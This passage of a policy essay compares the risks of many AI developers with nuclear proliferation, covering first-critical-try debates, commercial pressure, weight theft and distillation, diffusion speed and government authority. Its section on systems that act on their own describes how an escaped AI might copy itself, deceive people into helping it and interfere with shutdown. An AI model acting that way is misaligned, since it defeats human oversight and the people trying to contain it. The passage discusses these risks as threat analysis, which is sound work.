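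People who believe in critical attempts think AI has no such limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must get the first sufficiently dangerous system right on the first try, because a failure would kill everyone. Developers can practise only on weaker systems, and a method that controls those may not control a stronger one.

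Gradualists expect smaller failures first. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts that there will be a first critical try but thinks developers can learn from experiments and failures before it. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), likens the danger from AI more to nuclear winter, the cooling and famine that could follow a nuclear war, than to the explosions themselves. It warns that treating AI as a sudden, total threat could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race.

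The two views have opposite implications for how many developers there should be. If early failures are small and everyone hears about them, ten developers will produce warnings sooner than two, and all ten can learn from each warning. If the first serious failure cannot be recovered from, extra developers only make it more likely.

The incidents of summer 2026 support the gradualists so far, because they were small, came before anything worse, and led to new precautions. But they can't show that people will learn enough from such warnings before a critical attempt, which Christiano agrees is coming. Even a low probability of a final failure matters a great deal. A 5 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone would mean about 400 million expected deaths.

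Waltz's limit is also less secure than it seemed in 1981, two years before the first major study of nuclear winter. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people. The figure depends on disputed assumptions about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. If it is right, Waltz was too relaxed about small nuclear states, and the gap between the nuclear case and AI is narrower, though many people would survive even that war. Because a single failure could do more harm with AI, having many developers is more dangerous than the nuclear case suggests. The difference is much smaller if the gradualists are right about how much people will learn in time.

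### Systems that act on their own

Nuclear weapons have no aims of their own, and neither did the crude doomsday device that people feared in the Cold War. Rehman writes in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that nuclear security comes down to controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

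An AI accident could be harder to contain than a nuclear one. The bombs that fell at Goldsboro could not move or resist the crews sent to disarm them. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control might copy itself to other computers, deceive people into helping it, and interfere with attempts to shut it down. One developer's failure could then become a continuing problem for all the others, whereas an accidental nuclear explosion is over in a moment unless somebody mistakes it for an attack.

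Rehman adds that others could cause such a failure by accident. Military forces already feed false data to one another's sensors. Doing this to a rival's advanced AI system might damage whatever keeps the system acting as its owner intends. He suggests that this risk may eventually lead nuclear powers to agree not to tamper with certain systems. If there were more developers, there would be more systems to tamper with and more people with a motive to tamper with them.

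But agency can also make a system safer. A missile cannot refuse an order, whereas companies train their models to refuse to help with crimes. An AI system might question a suspicious instruction, as Petrov questioned a suspicious warning. It might also notice that another developer's system had escaped its developer's control and help people contain it, while one country's warheads are no help when another has an accident.

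Each new developer therefore adds a system that might escape and a system that might help catch an escaped one. The second would help much less if it shared a flaw with the escaped system, and developers' failures do appear to be partly correlated. An escaped system could also ignore laws and property rights that its pursuers had to respect, but the pursuers would probably have far more computers.

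Because AI systems can act on their own, each AI developer can clearly fail in a way that no nuclear state can. How this affects the choice between many developers and a few will remain an open question until someone shows whether one company's AI can reliably restrain another's.

### Restraint costs more when a product has to be used

A state gets most of the benefit of a nuclear weapon from deterrence, so it loses very little by never firing it. A company, however, earns nothing from an AI model until someone uses it. Horowitz and Kahn point out that companies have a financial reason to make their models widely available.

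Countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still keep peaceful nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* that a power station can run safely without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries, which aim to keep nuclear energy separate from weapons in this way. AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps chemists make new medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A developer that holds the system back gives up the medicines too.

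A nuclear state can also stop building warheads once it has enough, as Waltz argued. Klyman and Piliero point out that the advantages of better AI do not level off in the same way. A company whose model was the best in the world a year ago will lose customers if it stops improving it.

These losses depend on having rivals. A monopolist that delays a product for three months mostly gets the same money three months later, but a company with competitors may lose customers for good. Amodei proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model, which would use up a third to a half of a six-month lead. By contrast, France loses nothing to Britain by going another year without firing its missiles, even though nuclear-armed rivals also watch each other closely.

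Millions of people using an AI model every day will at least find many of its faults, whereas nobody can learn much about nuclear war from weapons that are never fired. A company that sells a faulty model may also lose money quickly, which gives it a reason to fix the fault.

However, the public sees only the models that companies release. A developer can use a stronger model internally, to write code or do AI research, and benefit from it for months before any customer does. The research model in the attack on Hugging Face was one of these internal models. Withholding a model from the public is therefore a much weaker form of restraint than leaving a missile in its silo, and a company may find it easier to promise not to release a model than to stop using it internally. Because developers need to use their AI, many competing developers are more dangerous than the same number of nuclear states.

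### Copying the weights, or only the abilities

A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Klyman and Piliero note that spies can fairly easily detect reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders. Horowitz and Kahn describe the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons as essentially an export cartel, which works because its members control something others can't get elsewhere.

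They find no real equivalent in AI. The nearest is the advanced chip. One company in Taiwan makes most of the best ones, using machines from one company in the Netherlands, but smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about chips because few countries can make the ones needed to train a powerful model. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because controlling chips can limit who trains a frontier model but does much less to limit who has one afterwards.

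A trained model is a file of numbers, so unlike with a warhead, a thief can copy it without removing the original. The owner may never know, and the thief can make a further copy for every computer able to run one. If a company publishes its model's weights, anyone can copy the model. Klyman and Piliero add that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further on dangerous data.

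Someone can also copy much of what a model can do without obtaining the file. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

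The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The campaigns had begun by late 2024, and the Chinese government probably knew about them. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their developers. They also sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it has greatly reduced the time and money they need to train a frontier model.

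Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had already responded in talks that July by defending distillation as a standard technique. The American agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate and useful, but they object to its scale, the deception, and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its own answer. If the official is right, a pause by the leading American companies would slow the Chinese ones too, because they depend on American models. If the other two are right, the Chinese companies could catch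 up during a pause and then go ahead.

Because AI models can be copied, the number of developers understates the number of people who hold a dangerous capability. Each additional developer is also another place a model can leak from. If each had a 5 per cent chance a year of publishing a dangerous model or losing it to thieves, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 14 per cent with three developers and 40 per cent with ten. One leak would be enough to spread the model everywhere, whereas stealing a warhead would give the thief only a single weapon.

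For misuse, then, having many developers is more dangerous than the nuclear case suggests. Limiting their number might also achieve little, because even if there were only three developers, millions of people would have a model once one developer published its weights. Copying matters less for loss of control during the training of a new frontier model, which still takes a huge amount of computing power.

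### Seven states in 35 years

Waltz counted seven nuclear states in 1981. They had appeared over 35 years, about one every six years after the United States, and he called this slowness "fortunate". The pace has since fallen. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) count nine, 81 years after the first bomb.

How fast AI has spread depends on what counts as having it. The number of developers with the resources to lead has hardly changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Epoch AI counts five. Only xAI was founded after that release, and Google has since merged its two AI labs into one.

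Measuring against a fixed level of capability gives a very different result. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the best model available, in March 2023. By the end of 2024, according to Simon Willison's *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, 18 organisations had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. Excluding OpenAI, an average of about one organisation passed GPT-4 every five or six weeks. The ranking measures which answers people prefer, not how dangerous the models are, and GPT-4 was not a catastrophic technology. But if a later model is catastrophic, many other developers could reach the same level within two years.

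The cost of training an AI model to any given level of capability also falls quickly, while nothing similar has happened to the cost of enriching uranium. Kembery cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality about every 8.4 months. Over five years, that would reduce the requirement by a factor of about 140, though the estimate's range of 5.3 to 13 months would put the factor anywhere from about 2,500 down to 25. Kembery reports that better methods and cheaper computing together could plausibly cut the cost a thousandfold within five years. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 would cost about as much to train in 2029 as a family car.

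Rehman gives a reason to worry less about this speed. The first atomic bombs changed world politics almost at once, but history suggests that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy. He cites Jeffrey Ding's argument that a country's ability to use such a technology often matters more than its ability to invent it. If the same is true of powerful AI, governments may have time to adapt even when new developers appear quickly.

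That is reassuring about jobs and military power, but less so about accidents, because a single developer can lose control of a system long before most companies have learned to use it. Waltz also valued having time to learn, which was more useful with nuclear weapons because they stayed much the same for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, so what they learn from one may not apply to the next, as AISI found when it gave newer models open internet access.

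Speed therefore makes having many AI developers more dangerous than the nuclear case suggests, and it removes one of the two conditions on which Waltz based his optimism. So far, the top developers' lead over the rest has remained short. If it were growing, a critic could reasonably object that the important developers are still the same handful as in 2022.

### Companies have governments above them

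Unlike the states in Waltz's theory, AI companies have a government above them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got them back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

No nuclear state has had this power over another. When the United States wanted Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962, it had to blockade the island and risk a war.

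The legal basis for the government's power over AI companies is less clear than its effect. An executive order in June 2026 called only for a voluntary framework, in which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. So outsiders cannot tell how well the government judges which models are dangerous.

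Even so, a government can order all the companies in its country to slow down together, which rival companies cannot easily arrange themselves. All five frontier developers on Epoch AI's list are American, so one government could give them all the same order. Under such an order, having five companies instead of one need not lead to more racing.

A government's power over AI developers stops at its border. The US government made Anthropic withdraw its models, but it could not order DeepSeek to stop distilling American ones, so the three security agencies advised the victims on how to protect themselves. No higher authority governs the United States and China on AI, just as none governs them on nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments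 a reason to control their own developers, although a country could still break it.

Governments also have to be able to detect the developers they want to control. Kembery points out that the American and European rules of the time targeted models trained with a very large amount of computing power. Those rules would miss a dangerous small model, or one that a group had trained on scattered computers. A government's authority over the largest developers becomes less useful as developers become smaller and more numerous.

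A government may also use its authority to speed AI up. Rehman notes that Abraham Lincoln took over the telegraph network and requisitioned railways during the Civil War, and that the United States could use emergency powers to make AI companies support its armed forces in a war with China. In such a crisis, the government would probably push the companies to take more risks.

Despite these limits, several AI companies under one government are less dangerous than the same number of independent nuclear states, if that government wants caution and knows what the companies are doing. Government authority makes little difference to rivalry between companies in different countries. This fits LaRoche and Panda's advice to start by governing AI at home, where governments already have the power to do it.

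The table compares the six differences by their effect on the danger of having many developers.

| Difference | Nuclear weapons | AI | Many AI developers, compared with the nuclear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of one failure | Waltz expected any disaster caused by a small nuclear state to stay regional | A critical attempt could end in a failure that nobody can undo; gradualists expect smaller failures first | More dangerous, but by much less if people learn enough from the smaller failures |
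| Agency | A warhead has no aims | A system may act against its developer, or help to stop another system that does | Open |
| Use | A weapon deters while nobody uses it | A model pays only when someone uses it, so holding back can mean losing customers to rivals | More dangerous |
| Copying | Bomb material is scarce, and its movements are fairly easy to notice | People can copy weights exactly and distil abilities | More dangerous for misuse; less effect on loss of control in training |
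| Speed | Seven states in 35 years | 17 other organisations passed GPT-4 in under two years, though few can lead | More dangerous |
| Authority | No power stands above states | Governments can order companies to withdraw models | Less dangerous within one country; little change between countries |
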